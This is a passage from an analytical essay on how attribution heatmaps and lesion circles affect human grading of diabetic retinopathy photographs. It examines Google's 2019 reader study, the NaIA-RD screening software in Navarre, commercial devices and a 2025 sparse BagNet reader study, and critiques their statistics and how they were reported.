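Trade coverage gives a different size for this effect. Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, which covers a talk Rahimy gave in October 2018, puts accuracy on diseased eyes at 48% unassisted, 50% with grades only and 62% with grades plus heatmap. The first and last figures match the earlier abstract after rounding, but the middle one does not. If it were right, the grades would have added only 2 points and the heatmap another 12. That would be hard to reconcile with the published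 conclusion that the two kinds of assistance usually worked equally well, so 50% is probably a mistake.

Taly and colleagues found that the heatmap gave an additional benefit for three groups of photographs: those of eyes with some retinopathy on which the model was uncertain, those of poor quality, and those of proliferative disease with signs that graders often missed. They give the example of scars from panretinal photocoagulation, a laser treatment that places many small burns across the outer retina. A scar can be easy to recognise once a grader looks at it, so it makes sense that marking it would help.

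Similar reasoning applies when the model is uncertain. If the bar chart is split between mild and moderate, a grader learns that something is ambiguous but not where to look, and a heatmap can show where. These ideas are useful for deciding when to show a heatmap, but they are less certain than the main results because researchers who examine many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

### Why marks might mislead on healthy eyes

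According to Van Craenendonck and colleagues, the study's explanation for the loss was that heatmaps could cause graders to grade eyes without retinopathy as diseased. The effect diminished as graders learned to use the heatmaps.

This account identifies the kind of error and suggests that inexperience contributed to it, but it doesn't explain why the marks misled people. Graders may have misunderstood what the marks meant. Healthy eyes get marks too, as evidence for the grade "none". Graders know from training that unusual spots on a retina are often lesions, so someone new to heatmaps could easily take a green patch for a suspected lesion when the network had used it as evidence of health.

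A mark could also do harm by prompting graders to look more closely at normal tissue. Suppose a heatmap marks five places on a healthy eye, and a grader has a 1% chance at each one of mistaking a speck of dust or a bit of pigment for a microaneurysm. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A single microaneurysm is enough to change the grade from none to mild, but the same mistake usually wouldn't change the grade of an eye with many real lesions.

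A third explanation is that heatmaps made graders more willing to call disease without making them any better at recognising it. *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning for eye care specialists* (Sayres, Hammel and Liu, 2020) explains the theory behind this distinction but does not apply it to the heatmap study. When a grader looks for a microaneurysm, their suspicion is higher on average if one is present, and they call disease when that suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more cases, but always with more false alarms. Better information widens the gap in suspicion between diseased and healthy eyes, so a grader can find more cases without raising the false alarm rate.

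The usual measure of the separation is

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{specificity})$$

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(97.7%) is about 2. Applied to the averages in the study, the formula gives 2.65 for unassisted grading, 2.91 for grades only and 2.91 for grades plus heatmap. The scores improved the separation, and the heatmap left it where it was.

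This fits the idea that graders with heatmaps only lowered their threshold. The calculation is rough because it assumes two bell curves of equal width and uses averages over ten people who may have had different thresholds. It also covers only the boundary between mild and moderate disease, and heatmaps may have helped graders choose among the higher levels.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If graders misread the marks, training should help, and it is encouraging that the effect faded. If marks on normal tissue are the problem, a programme could hide the heatmap when the model predicts no disease. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports that the developers of the screening system in Navarre did this, citing the 2019 study. Graders would still see heatmaps on healthy eyes that the model wrongly flags.

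### Confidence and time

Rahimy told Ophthalmology Times that graders were more confident when they saw the model's grades than when they worked unassisted, and more confident still when they also saw the heatmap. Accuracy also rose at each step for eyes with retinopathy, but for healthy eyes it fell when graders saw the heatmap.

We can't tell from an overall rise in confidence whether graders became more confident only where they became more accurate. Suppose confidence rose by 0.4 on the five-point scale for the 30% of photographs with retinopathy and did not change for the rest. The average over all photographs would rise by 0.12. The average would also rise by 0.12 if confidence rose by that amount on every photograph, but then heatmaps would have made graders more confident about healthy eyes, where they made more mistakes.

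The difference matters because a confident grader moves on without looking again or asking a colleague, as a doubtful one might. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare graders' confidence in right and wrong grades, separately for healthy and diseased eyes.

According to Rahimy, graders also took longer with each added level of assistance, whether or not the eye had retinopathy. This is expected, because a bar chart and a heatmap give them more to look at. The delay is a drawback in screening, where most photographs are normal and a grader would otherwise pass them quickly.

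Grading time fell during the experiment in all three conditions, most sharply with the heatmap. The fall in the unassisted condition must reflect general practice at the task, or perhaps some haste, since there was no display to learn. The steeper fall with heatmaps may show that graders were learning to read them. But grading was also slowest with heatmaps, so the same proportional speedup would save more time there. For example, if unassisted grading took a hypothetical 30 seconds and grading with a heatmap 60, and practice halved both, the times would fall by 15 and 30 seconds without any special learning. The steeper fall therefore does not mean that heatmaps would eventually add no time.

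If overcalling faded with practice, the average loss on healthy eyes overstates the loss for a grader after months of use. Each grader saw about 600 heatmaps, about 420 of them on healthy eyes if the conditions were balanced. A busy screening service could get through 600 images in a few weeks. Training graders before they started might avoid much of the loss, and Sayres, Hammel and Liu mention a recommendation to train clinicians carefully in using AI tools. But the study did not follow graders long enough to show whether the loss would disappear.

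### Generalists, specialists and the model alone

The benefit of assistance depended on who was grading. General ophthalmologists were significantly less accurate than the model without assistance and matched it with assistance. Retina specialists were about as accurate as the model without assistance and more accurate than it with assistance.

The generalists may have combined the model's advice with their own judgement and happened to match its accuracy. Or they may often have copied the model's highest-scoring grade, since copying it every time would make them exactly as accurate as the model. Accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right. The specialists must have contributed something of their own, because copying could not have made them more accurate than the model.

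The two abstracts differ on who outperformed the model. Taly and colleagues name retina fellows and trainees, while the published abstract names retina specialists. The final study had only four specialists and one fellow, so either claim is based on very few people.

Chief Healthcare Executive gives unassisted accuracy as 46.3% for the generalists and 62.3% for the retina specialists, against 57.9% for the model. The article does not specify which photographs these figures cover, but they are probably of diseased eyes, since the model scored a similar 57.5% on those in the earlier abstract. The graders' figures match the abstract less well. With five generalists at 46.3% and four specialists at 62.3%, the ten graders would average 48.1% even if the fellow got every grade wrong, and 53% or 54% if the fellow scored between the two groups. The earlier abstract gives 47.5%. Either Google's analysis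 changed between the two versions or the article misreports a figure. In both cases, the earlier abstract is only a rough guide to how much assistance helped.

Ophthalmology 360 quotes Rahimy's "take-home message" that doctor and machine together are better than either alone. This is true of the retina specialists' five-step accuracy but less clear for the decision to refer. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the model alone would find 97 of the 100 cases and make 69 false referrals, based on the sensitivity and specificity that Krause and colleagues measured. The graders in the 2019 study, with grades and heatmap, would find 89 cases and make about 41 false referrals.

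Whether the model or the assisted graders did better depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary appointment. By the rough measure of separation used above, the model scores 3.3 and the assisted graders 2.9, so the graders' lower rate of false referrals does not come from being better at distinguishing referable disease. The two sets of photographs were not identical, and graders saw the model's scores, not a recommendation to refer at this threshold. Still, the comparison suggests that graders often decided against referral when the model's scores correctly indicated referable disease.

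### How Google and the press reported the results

The journal released the study online on 13 December 2018, before the April 2019 print issue, and Sayres and Krause described it on Google's research blog the same day. They wrote that graders' accuracy increased significantly and their confidence improved when they saw the model's scores and heatmaps. They did not mention the loss of accuracy on healthy eyes.

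They illustrated the benefit with two photographs, comparing unassisted graders with graders who saw only the model's scores. In the first, the adjudicators had found proliferative disease. Two of three unassisted graders missed it, and all three who saw the scores caught it. In the second, the adjudicators had found moderate disease, and two of three unassisted graders saw none. The model's highest score was also for "none", but it gave some weight to "moderate", and all three graders who saw the scores graded the photograph correctly.

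The photograph of moderate disease shows why a bar chart of the model's scores can be more useful than a single grade. If the scores were, say, 0.5 for none, 0.1 for mild and 0.4 for moderate, showing only the top grade would have steered graders towards the wrong answer, while the chart gave them a reason to look again. This supports showing a model's uncertainty, which does not require an attribution method.

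Neither example is strong evidence by itself. In each, four of six graders were right. If those four right answers were distributed at random, all three assisted graders would be right one time in five. Google also chose the examples from nearly 1,800 photographs, presumably because they illustrated the benefit well. The averages are stronger evidence, and they also show a clear effect of the scores.

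Unlike Google's post, Chief Healthcare Executive and Ophthalmology 360's *Algorithm Appears to Aid Diabetic Retinopathy Accuracy* reported that accuracy fell for patients without retinopathy. Other trade outlets left this out. Health Imaging's *Eye doctors using AI beat unassisted docs, AI alone* quotes the researchers' conclusion that, with more transparency, assistance can lift graders above what they or the model achieve alone. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* mentions higher accuracy, greater confidence and longer grading times, and adds that the researchers considered their results preliminary. Someone who read only these last two articles or Google's post could reasonably conclude that heatmaps had helped with all patients.

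Sayres gave a narrower account of the 2019 study in a 2020 review with Hammel and Liu, which matches the published results better than the blog post does. They cite the study as evidence that showing the range of a model's scores improved performance "in simulated settings". They mention pixel attribution separately, as one of several methods that may help clinicians understand predictions, and do not cite the study as proof that it does.

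### Limits of the experiment

The study's strengths include a reference standard adjudicated by three specialists, a condition with scores but no heatmap, and a sample in which a large majority of eyes were healthy, as in a screening programme. An experiment with only diseased eyes would have shown heatmaps raising accuracy and missed the harm. Google's researchers also published an unfavourable result about a method that one of them, Ankur Taly, had helped invent.

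The study's almost 18,000 readings were enough to measure each grader's performance well, but ten graders were too few to establish how much other people would vary. It compared only five generalists with four specialists. All ten graders were ophthalmologists, but Rahimy expected that optometrists, endocrinologists and general physicians would also use such systems and would need different levels of assistance. People with less training in reading retinas might gain more from a mark on a lesion, but they might also find it harder to dismiss a mark on healthy tissue.

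The graders worked in a simulated setting, where a wrong grade had no consequences for a patient. In a clinic, fear of missing disease might make them follow the heatmap more readily, while time pressure might lead them to ignore it. The study measured agreement with a reference standard, not whether patients kept their sight. Sayres, Hammel and Liu wrote in 2020 that researchers had not yet assessed how AI in eye care affects patients' outcomes.

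The study also tested only one model and one style of heatmap. Another model would make different mistakes, and another attribution method would mark different areas. Van Craenendonck and colleagues note that the choice of method could affect a grader's judgement. Fewer marks on normal tissue might have reduced overcalling, and more marks on lesions might have raised sensitivity further.

The study's most important limitation for judging integrated gradients is that no condition showed a different or random heatmap. Graders spent longer on photographs with heatmaps, and looking longer may reveal more disease wherever the marks fall. Researchers could test this by showing some graders the real heatmap and others a heatmap from a different photograph, with the same scores beside both. If the two groups did equally well, any benefit would come from having marks on the screen, not from the accuracy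 of the attributions. Without that comparison, the study cannot show that the attributions produced even the extra 4.6 points on diseased eyes.

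## Overlays in routine eye screening

The University Hospital of Navarre, in Spain, has used integrated gradients in routine eye screening since July 2020. Its software, NaIA-RD, recommends whether to refer each patient, and circles suspected lesions when it recommends referral for retinopathy. After the hospital introduced the software, the programme's general practitioners agreed with it more often, and more patients went on to have an eye examination. But the hospital did not compare the software with and without circles, so its results do not show whether the circles helped. Some commercial screening products also show heatmaps, but the main products in the United States return only a result.

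### The programme in Navarre

The hospital has invited people with type 2 diabetes for yearly photographs since 2015, and it screened nearly 8,000 in 2023. A nurse usually takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc. One of four specially trained GPs grades them on the international scale and refers the patient if the disease is more than mild or the photographs are too poor to grade. An ophthalmologist then reviews the referred patient's photographs, history and blood-sugar results and decides whether the patient needs an examination in person.

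The GPs had been failing to refer many patients who needed it. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, by the software's developers, compares 122 of their decisions with the majority vote of three ophthalmologists, who considered 30 of the patients referable. The GPs had a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 94%. On the same photographs, NaIA-RD had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. Because only 30 patients were referable, the confidence interval for the GPs' sensitivity is wide, from 27% to 63%, but its upper end is still far below the software's 94%.

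GPs now see NaIA-RD's proposal before the photographs. If they accept it, the hospital's computer system writes the clinical report. NaIA-RD also supplies a higher-contrast copy of each photograph, and GPs can sort their waiting cases by its scores.

### From a photograph to a set of circles

NaIA-RD consists of three neural networks. One selects the photographs centred on the macula and the disc, since nurses often take extra ones. Another checks whether the macula photograph is clear enough to grade. The third estimates the probability of referable retinopathy in each photograph. The software proposes referral if this probability is high enough in either one, or if the macula photograph is not clear enough.

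The developers set the threshold for retinopathy at a probability of 10%. They thought it would confuse GPs to see a referral proposal beside so low a number, so the software rescales the probability p to a score s that equals 0.5 at the threshold:

$$s = \begin{cases} 5p & \text{if } p \le 0.1 \\ 0.5\left(1 + \dfrac{p - 0.1}{0.9}\right) & \text{if } p > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

A probability of 28% becomes a score of 0.6. A GP who read that score as a probability would think disease was more than twice as likely as the network estimated.

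When the third network flags retinopathy, the software runs integrated gradients on it with the Captum library, using Gaussian quadrature with 20 steps. The developers chose the method because it can highlight small lesions and needs no change to the network. Twenty steps is well below the 50 that Google suggests as a starting point. The approximation error probably matters less here than in Google's service, because GPs see only circles, which would barely change if the same pixels still had the highest scores.

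The software then groups the marked pixels with OPTICS, an algorithm that clusters nearby points. The developers set the maximum distance between neighbouring points at 23 pixels, about 3% of the width of the network's 700-pixel input image, and required at least four points per cluster. The software calculates a centre and a radius for each cluster, and the hospital's system draws the circle on the photograph.

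Clustering removes much of the scatter that makes raw integrated-gradients maps hard to read. If five high-scoring pixels lie on a haemorrhage and a sixth lies 100 pixels away, the software circles the haemorrhage and ignores the stray pixel. The same rule would leave out a tiny lesion with only two or three high-scoring pixels, and it might put two neighbouring lesions in one circle.

A circle also leaves the tissue inside it uncovered, so it does not reduce a lesion's contrast as a coloured heatmap can. But it shows less about the attributions, because its size depends on how widely the pixels are spread, not on how strongly they influenced the result. A loose group of weak scores can produce a larger circle than a compact group of strong ones.

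The developers say the circles usually highlight signs of retinopathy such as haemorrhages. They give one example but do not report how often the circles fall on healthy tissue or miss a lesion.

### Why negative results carry no circles

The developers based this decision on the 2019 study by Google's researchers, which they took to show that heatmaps can make graders more confident and more accurate but also slower. They concluded that software should show heatmaps only for positive predictions, to save time. They do not mention that graders in the study became less accurate on healthy eyes when they saw heatmaps, which seems to me a stronger reason for the same choice.

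Under the rule, GPs don't have to look at marks on most patients' images. From July 2020 to the end of 2023, NaIA-RD proposed no referral in 73% of screenings.

The rule also creates a sharp cutoff. The GP sees a circle around a red dot that raises the estimated probability from 2% to 11%, but not around one that raises it only to 9%, although the attribution is nearly as large. A second look is most likely to change the decision for borderline eyes, so a lower threshold for circles than for referral might be useful, though it would also put more marks on healthy eyes.

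### Before and after the software arrived

The before-and-after study covers 19,828 patients screened before NaIA-RD was introduced and 22,962 screened afterwards. Many people are probably counted more than once, because the programme photographs them every year. The developers also ran the software on most of the older photographs, which let them measure how much GPs had agreed with it before they could see its proposals.

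Agreement more than doubled, from a kappa of 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. The share of screenings that led to an in-person examination rose from an average of 3.1% in 2018–2019 to 4.7% in 2022–2023, while the referral rate fell by 13%. The number of examinations per referral therefore rose by roughly three quarters. This ratio is only a rough measure of the GPs' judgement, because nurses refer some patients directly when the pressure in the eye is high.

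The choice of years makes the improvement look larger. The examination rate had been falling since 2015 and reached its lowest point, 2.6%, in 2019. The later rates were similar to those in the programme's early years. Some of the earlier fall may have occurred because patients leave the programme when an ophthalmologist calls them in, so those who remain are healthier on average. The pandemic may also have delayed screening for some people, giving their disease time to progress before the next photograph. The developers acknowledge that without a control group they cannot credit the improvement to the software alone.

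The four GPs responded to the software very differently.

| GP | Screenings | Accepted referral proposals | Accepted non-referral proposals | Referred | Sent for examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23% | 99.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61% | 98.0% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 87% | 94.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29% | 98.5% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

Differences among patients do not explain this. The hospital assigned cases at random, and the figures in the table imply that NaIA-RD proposed referral for 27%, 25% and 29% of the patients seen by GPs 1, 2 and 3. GP 4 left the programme in 2021.

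For every 1,000 patients, GP 3 referred 229 more than GP 1, and 95 more were examined. Each additional examination took about 2.4 additional referrals. GP 1 handled almost half of all screenings, and at GP 3's examination rate, about 1,000 more of GP 1's patients would have been examined. An examination does not necessarily lead to a diagnosis, however, and the developers could not assess whether patients had better eye health after the software was introduced.

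### The proposals that GPs accepted and rejected

Overall, GPs accepted 98% of non-referral proposals but only 49% of referral proposals. A high acceptance rate for non-referral proposals is to be expected, because most people in a screening programme have no referable disease and a GP working alone would usually reach the same conclusion as the software. GP 1 had the highest rate largely because GP 1 referred few people.

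The developers also examined 180 cases in which a GP had referred a patient against the software's advice, though their agreement rates imply more than 300 such cases. The reviewing ophthalmologists had found no retinopathy in 150 of them and moderate disease in two. They had graded one as severe, but another ophthalmologist found no signs of disease in the photographs, and the developers attributed the grade to a data error. They conclude that GPs found no sight-threatening disease that NaIA-RD had missed. This is only partly reassuring, because the count excludes any case in which the software missed disease and the GP accepted its proposal, since no ophthalmologist saw those photographs.

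The rejected referral proposals are more worrying. GPs rejected about 3,100 of them, by my calculation from the acceptance rates. In a blind review of a sample of 328 from 2020 and 2021, an ophthalmologist judged 306 (93%) to be referable. By that standard, the GPs were usually wrong to reject the software's advice.

The sample does not represent all the rejected proposals. The developers took only cases the GP had graded as mild retinopathy, because they wanted the hardest ones. GPs may have been right more often when they saw no disease. The result also depends on where one ophthalmologist drew the line between mild and moderate disease, and specialists often disagree about that.

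### What the circles contributed

Those 328 cases suggest that a circle can help a GP find a lesion but not identify it. A GP who graded an eye as mild had already seen signs of disease, presumably microaneurysms. If the software circled a red dot in such an eye, the GP still had to decide whether it was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, and only a haemorrhage would raise the grade above mild.

The effect of the circles is also hard to separate from that of the other changes in July 2020. GPs received the proposals, scores, sharper photographs and automatic reports at the same time, and any of these could have increased agreement. The automatic report gives a busy GP a reason to accept a proposal whether or not the circles are convincing, and stronger contrast can reveal a haemorrhage without any attribution. In Google's 2019 study, the model's scores seem to have mattered more than the heatmap.

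The acceptance rate for referral proposals also doesn't measure how often circles were accepted, because some proposals have none. NaIA-RD also proposes referral when a photograph is too poor to grade, and it draws no circles if that is the only reason. The share of screenings it considered ungradable rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, possibly because of the pandemic, and fell to 7% in 2023. In 2021 it proposed referral in 35% of screenings, so about 60% of its referral proposals concerned image quality. The developers report that GPs lowered their standards and tried to grade the poor photographs anyway.

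As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60 of 100 referral proposals concern image quality and 40 concern retinopathy. If GPs accept 30% of the first group and 80% of the second, they accept 18 + 32 = 50 proposals in all. An overall acceptance rate of about one half is therefore compatible with GPs following most of the proposals that carried circles, and equally compatible with GPs ignoring the circles.

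All four GPs saw the same kind of circles, yet their acceptance rates ranged from 23% to 87%. GP 1's agreement with the software rose from a kappa of 0.05 in 2019 to between 0.20 and 0.32 in later years, but GP 1 still rejected three out of four referral proposals. The circles did not bring the GPs to a common standard. The developers suspect that the GPs lacked a shared protocol and trusted the software to different degrees.

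The hospital could test the circles fairly easily, because it stores them as annotations, separately from the photograph. It could hide them for a random half of the patients flagged for retinopathy, then compare how often GPs referred patients in each group and how many of the referred patients needed an examination. With thousands of screenings a year, the trial would soon collect more GP readings than any laboratory study is likely to.

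### Overlays in commercial products

The hospital considered buying a product before it built its own. The developers compared six devices that carried the CE mark, which allows a manufacturer to sell a device in the European Union: IDx-DR, EyeArt, Retmarker, OphtAI, RetCAD and SELENA+. They objected that few of the devices offered interpretable results or enhanced photographs, and that none fully supported the hospital's patients, cameras and way of storing images. They relied on public information from before 2024 and did not contact the manufacturers, and they advise against using the comparison as a buying guide.

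*Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (Grzybowski and Jin, 2026) reviews 13 systems and reports heatmaps for three of them, SELENA+, OphthAI (called OphtAI in the earlier comparison) and LuxIA. It describes a fourth, Mona DR, as having "explainable output". The method that produces the heatmaps is not named in the descriptions of these three products, so they are not evidence that manufacturers use integrated gradients.

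Some marks on retinal photographs come from lesion detectors rather than attribution methods. Retmarker, for example, tracks individual microaneurysms as they appear and disappear between visits, which requires software that detects lesions. A lesion detector marks whatever it recognises as a lesion, even if the lesion had no effect on the referral decision, whereas an attribution method marks whatever affected the decision, even if it is dust. The two kinds of mark can look identical on the screen, so a clinician would need to know which kind a product shows in order to interpret it.

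In the United States, the best-known products report a category for each patient or eye. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* reports that IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, was approved in 2018 and was the first AI system to meet, in a prospective study, targets that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set in advance. The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists three possible outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. Innolitics records the same three outputs for a later product, AEYE-DS.

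In its clearance summary for EyeArt, FDA (2023) lists two findings for each eye, one for more than mild retinopathy and one for disease that threatens sight. Each is negative, positive or ungradable. The summary's list of main outputs contains no overlay. A manufacturer could still show one in another version or country, so the list is good evidence of what the FDA cleared but weaker evidence of what every customer sees.

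Studies of the accuracy of Google's retinal model are separate from its researchers' 2019 test of heatmaps. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a 2022 study in Thailand in which a Google system, screening in real time, identified referable retinopathy with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The developers of NaIA-RD cite earlier Google studies from Thailand and India as examples of research that compares a model's accuracy with that of human graders, which they contrast with research on how a tool changes clinicians' decisions. Such accuracy figures measure the model's own grades, which would be the same whether or not anyone saw an overlay, so Google's results in the two countries support its model but not integrated gradients.

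### Why autonomous systems have less use for overlays

In Navarre and in Google's 2019 study, a person looked at the photograph and could disagree with the model. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that IDx-DR was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It advises referral to an eye specialist if the result is positive, and another screening in 12 months if it is negative. Nobody in the clinic has to grade the photograph, so an overlay has no grading decision to improve.

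The people who operate such a device may not be able to interpret an overlay. In the main trial of IDx-DR, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, the operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. They learned to take and submit good pictures but were not taught to tell a haemorrhage from a speck of dust. If a circle on an overlay looked wrong, they would have no sound basis for overruling the result.

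Approval doesn't depend on an overlay either. The FDA's requirements for this class of device include evidence of accuracy under realistic conditions, operator training, and labelling that explains what the device outputs, but not a visual explanation of each result. An overlay drawn after the decision cannot raise the device's sensitivity or specificity.

Overlays could still help an ophthalmologist who receives a referral find a small lesion faster by circling it, or help a manufacturer investigating false alarms discover that its network reacts to marks on the lens. These uses may explain why an autonomous system would offer heatmaps, as Grzybowski and Jin report that OphthAI does. But the ophthalmologist can examine the patient directly, and the manufacturer's engineers would be using the overlay after the patient's result has gone out.

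Navarre may itself move in this direction. The developers calculate that if NaIA-RD had worked without GPs since 2020, it would have referred 84% more patients to the ophthalmologist, but clinicians would have reviewed sets of photographs about 6,200 times instead of about 26,300. They plan to reduce human supervision and add features for the ophthalmologists. GPs would then no longer see the circles, and their usefulness would depend on how ophthalmologists used them.

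### What buyers cannot easily find out

Hospitals choosing an overlay have little public information about it. Grzybowski and Jin found that public regulatory documents seldom explain how attention modules, parts of a network that can highlight regions of the image, help a product meet expectations of transparency. They also caution that the resulting maps may not always reflect disease accurately. A buyer cannot tell whether a manufacturer's sample heatmap is typical without the name of the method and a measured rate of hits and misses.

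Even accuracy, which is easier to measure, is hard to compare across products. Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports that researchers invited 25 manufacturers' systems to an evaluation in North East London covering 1.2 million images, but only eight took part. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, which describes a test of four commercial systems in an African population, reports that studies comparing products by name remain uncommon, so health services struggle to assess products before buying. A useful comparison of overlays would also have to give the same graders the same photographs with and without each product's marks.

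## A 2025 grader study of a model built to show its evidence

Integrated gradients explains a network after it has been trained. A group at the University of Tübingen instead designed a network that calculates its diagnosis from a map of suspicious spots. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested the network with six ophthalmologists looking for early retinopathy. The ophthalmologists were right 61% of the time unassisted, 76% when they saw the network's prediction, and 79% when they also saw boxes around the suspicious spots. The boxes made grading about a quarter faster. The extra accuracy with the boxes came from eyes with mild disease and may be due to chance.

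### How the network builds its map

The network is a sparse BagNet, which Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues adapted from ResNet-50, a standard image network, in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (2023). A BagNet scores small patches of a picture separately, whereas the late layers of an ordinary network combine information from the whole picture. In a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, the patches are 33 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, so they form a grid of about 60 by 60.

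Each patch gets one score for "retinopathy" and one for "no retinopathy", and neither depends on anything outside the patch. The scores for one class, laid out in the order of the patches, form that class's evidence map. The network's overall score for class c is the average of the map:

$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_c^{ij}$$

where N is the number of patches along each side and A is the score of the patch in row i and column j. A last step converts the overall scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

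Suppose a picture had only four patches, and subtracting each patch's score for no retinopathy from its score for retinopathy gave 9, 0, 0 and −1. The average is 2, which the last step converts to an 88% probability of retinopathy. If the first patch had scored 0, the average would have been −0.25 and the probability 44%. Anyone with the map can work out a patch's contribution this way, without a baseline or an approximate integral.

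With an ordinary network, integrated gradients may give ten microaneurysms the same total attribution as one, so each receives a smaller share. In a BagNet, each microaneurysm's patch score would stay the same regardless of how many others there were.

A high score on the map shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there, because the network's processing within each patch is as opaque as any other network's. A patch containing a speck of dust could therefore score as high as one containing a haemorrhage.

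The word "sparse" refers to a change in training. A plain BagNet gives small positive and negative scores to patches all over the retina, which makes its map hard to read. The Tübingen group therefore trained the network to minimise

$$\text{CE} + \lambda\sum_{i,j,c}\left|A_c^{ij}\right|$$

where CE (cross-entropy) measures how wrong the predicted probabilities are and λ sets the weight of the second term. Every score other than zero adds to the total, so training pushes a score to zero unless it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself. On 15 photographs that an ophthalmologist had marked, 79% of the patches with positive scores contained a lesion, compared with 22% without the penalty.

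The design works less well for more advanced disease. When Djoumessi and colleagues trained a sparse BagNet to assign all five grades in 2023, it never identified severe retinopathy. It classified 95% of severe eyes and 70% of proliferative eyes as moderate. The researchers suggest that the network was not designed for the larger lesions in these grades. Severe disease also depends partly on how signs are spread over the four quarters of the retina, and averaging over patches discards their positions.

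### Accuracy on eleven collections

The network in the 2025 study classified photographs as showing either no retinopathy or any retinopathy, even mild, which made the output easier to produce but the boundary harder to draw. Djoumessi and colleagues started with 88,702 public photographs that EyePACS had released for a competition. EyePACS also supplied the images for Google's 2019 study. Software removed the poor-quality photographs, leaving 45,923, of which 34,350 were used for training.

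The sparse BagNet classified 90.6% of 6,956 test photographs correctly, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 91.4% correctly. The paper calls these results comparable, but the sparse network's sensitivity was lower, at 70.9% against 76.5%. It missed about 100 more of the 1,838 diseased eyes than the ResNet-50 did and raised about 50 fewer false alarms. A different threshold could change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the sparse network was also somewhat worse at ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones.

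The group then ran both networks, without retraining, on ten other collections from India, France, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, China, Brazil and Paraguay, but none from Africa. The sparse BagNet's accuracy ranged from 77% to 97%. It was more accurate than the ordinary network on five collections and less accurate on the other five, which is good evidence that scoring patches separately does not make a network unreliable on unfamiliar images.

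### Whether the boxes contain lesions

Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 of the test photographs, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate disease. The researchers drew patch-sized boxes around the highest-scoring points of each map and counted how many contained a marked lesion. The share was 96% for the sparse BagNet (94% in the paper's comparison with other methods) and 66% for guided backpropagation on the ordinary network. The paper reports that integrated gradients was also much less precise than the sparse BagNet.

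The 96% figure mostly reflects moderate disease. Marked lesions appeared in 97% of the boxes on moderate eyes but only 78% of those on mild eyes, where a grader most needs help. These figures average to 96% only if about 19 in 20 boxes were on moderate eyes. The test also ignored lesions without a box, which the researchers justify by saying that a grader does not need every lesion to reach a diagnosis.

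Every method got boxes of the same size, so scattered marks had no automatic advantage. But the networks differed as well as the methods, and some results for guided backpropagation are strangely low. It scored 14% on IDRiD, where Ayhan and colleagues had found it the best of 14 methods, and exactly zero on 84 diseased eyes from Finland. Boxes placed at random would probably hit a few lesions in that many eyes. The zero suggests that the maps consistently marked something else, such as the edge of the photograph, or that something went wrong in the processing. I would put more weight on the sparse BagNet's own scores than on the size of its lead. Those scores ranged from 66% to 97% on the five outside collections with marked lesions.

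The researchers also showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the network had classified as diseased with high confidence, but whose reference grade was "none". The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as a microaneurysm or exudates. In two examples with a single microaneurysm, one clinician diagnosed retinopathy and the other did not. Some of the network's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference grades, or cases without an agreed answer.

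### The reader study

The six ophthalmologists had 4 to 17 years of experience. Three had co-written the paper and marked the lesions on the 65 photographs. All six graded 60 photographs in each of three conditions: unassisted, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes. They decided only whether the eye had any retinopathy.

Each set of 60 had 20 healthy eyes, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on 15 of every 20, an accuracy of 75%. The table gives the number of correct readings in each condition, which I calculated from the published percentages.

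| Condition | Healthy, of 120 | Mild, of 120 | Moderate, of 120 | All, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 68 (57%) | 58 (48%) | 94 (78%) | 220 (61%) |
| Prediction | 101 (84%) | 74 (62%) | 98 (82%) | 273 (76%) |
| Prediction and boxes | 98 (82%) | 88 (73%) | 97 (81%) | 283 (79%) |

The prediction added 53 correct readings and the boxes added a net ten, with 14 more on mild eyes, three fewer on healthy eyes and one fewer on moderate eyes.

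Djoumessi and colleagues write in their introduction that the system brought a 17.5% improvement on mild disease, but that figure is the gain over all photographs, from 61.1% to 78.6%. On mild eyes, accuracy rose by 25 points, 13 from the prediction and 12 from the boxes. The researchers stress that on mild eyes only the condition with boxes was significantly better than unassisted grading (P = 0.0003, against P = 0.096 for the prediction alone). But the difference between the two assisted conditions, which is the direct test of the boxes, was not significant (P = 0.13).

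A gain on mild eyes is still plausible, because a box shows the grader where to use the magnifier. Graders with boxes were right on 73% of mild eyes, close to the 75% they would have reached by copying the network every time. They may have recognised lesions they would otherwise have missed, or the boxes may have persuaded them to accept the network's prediction more often.

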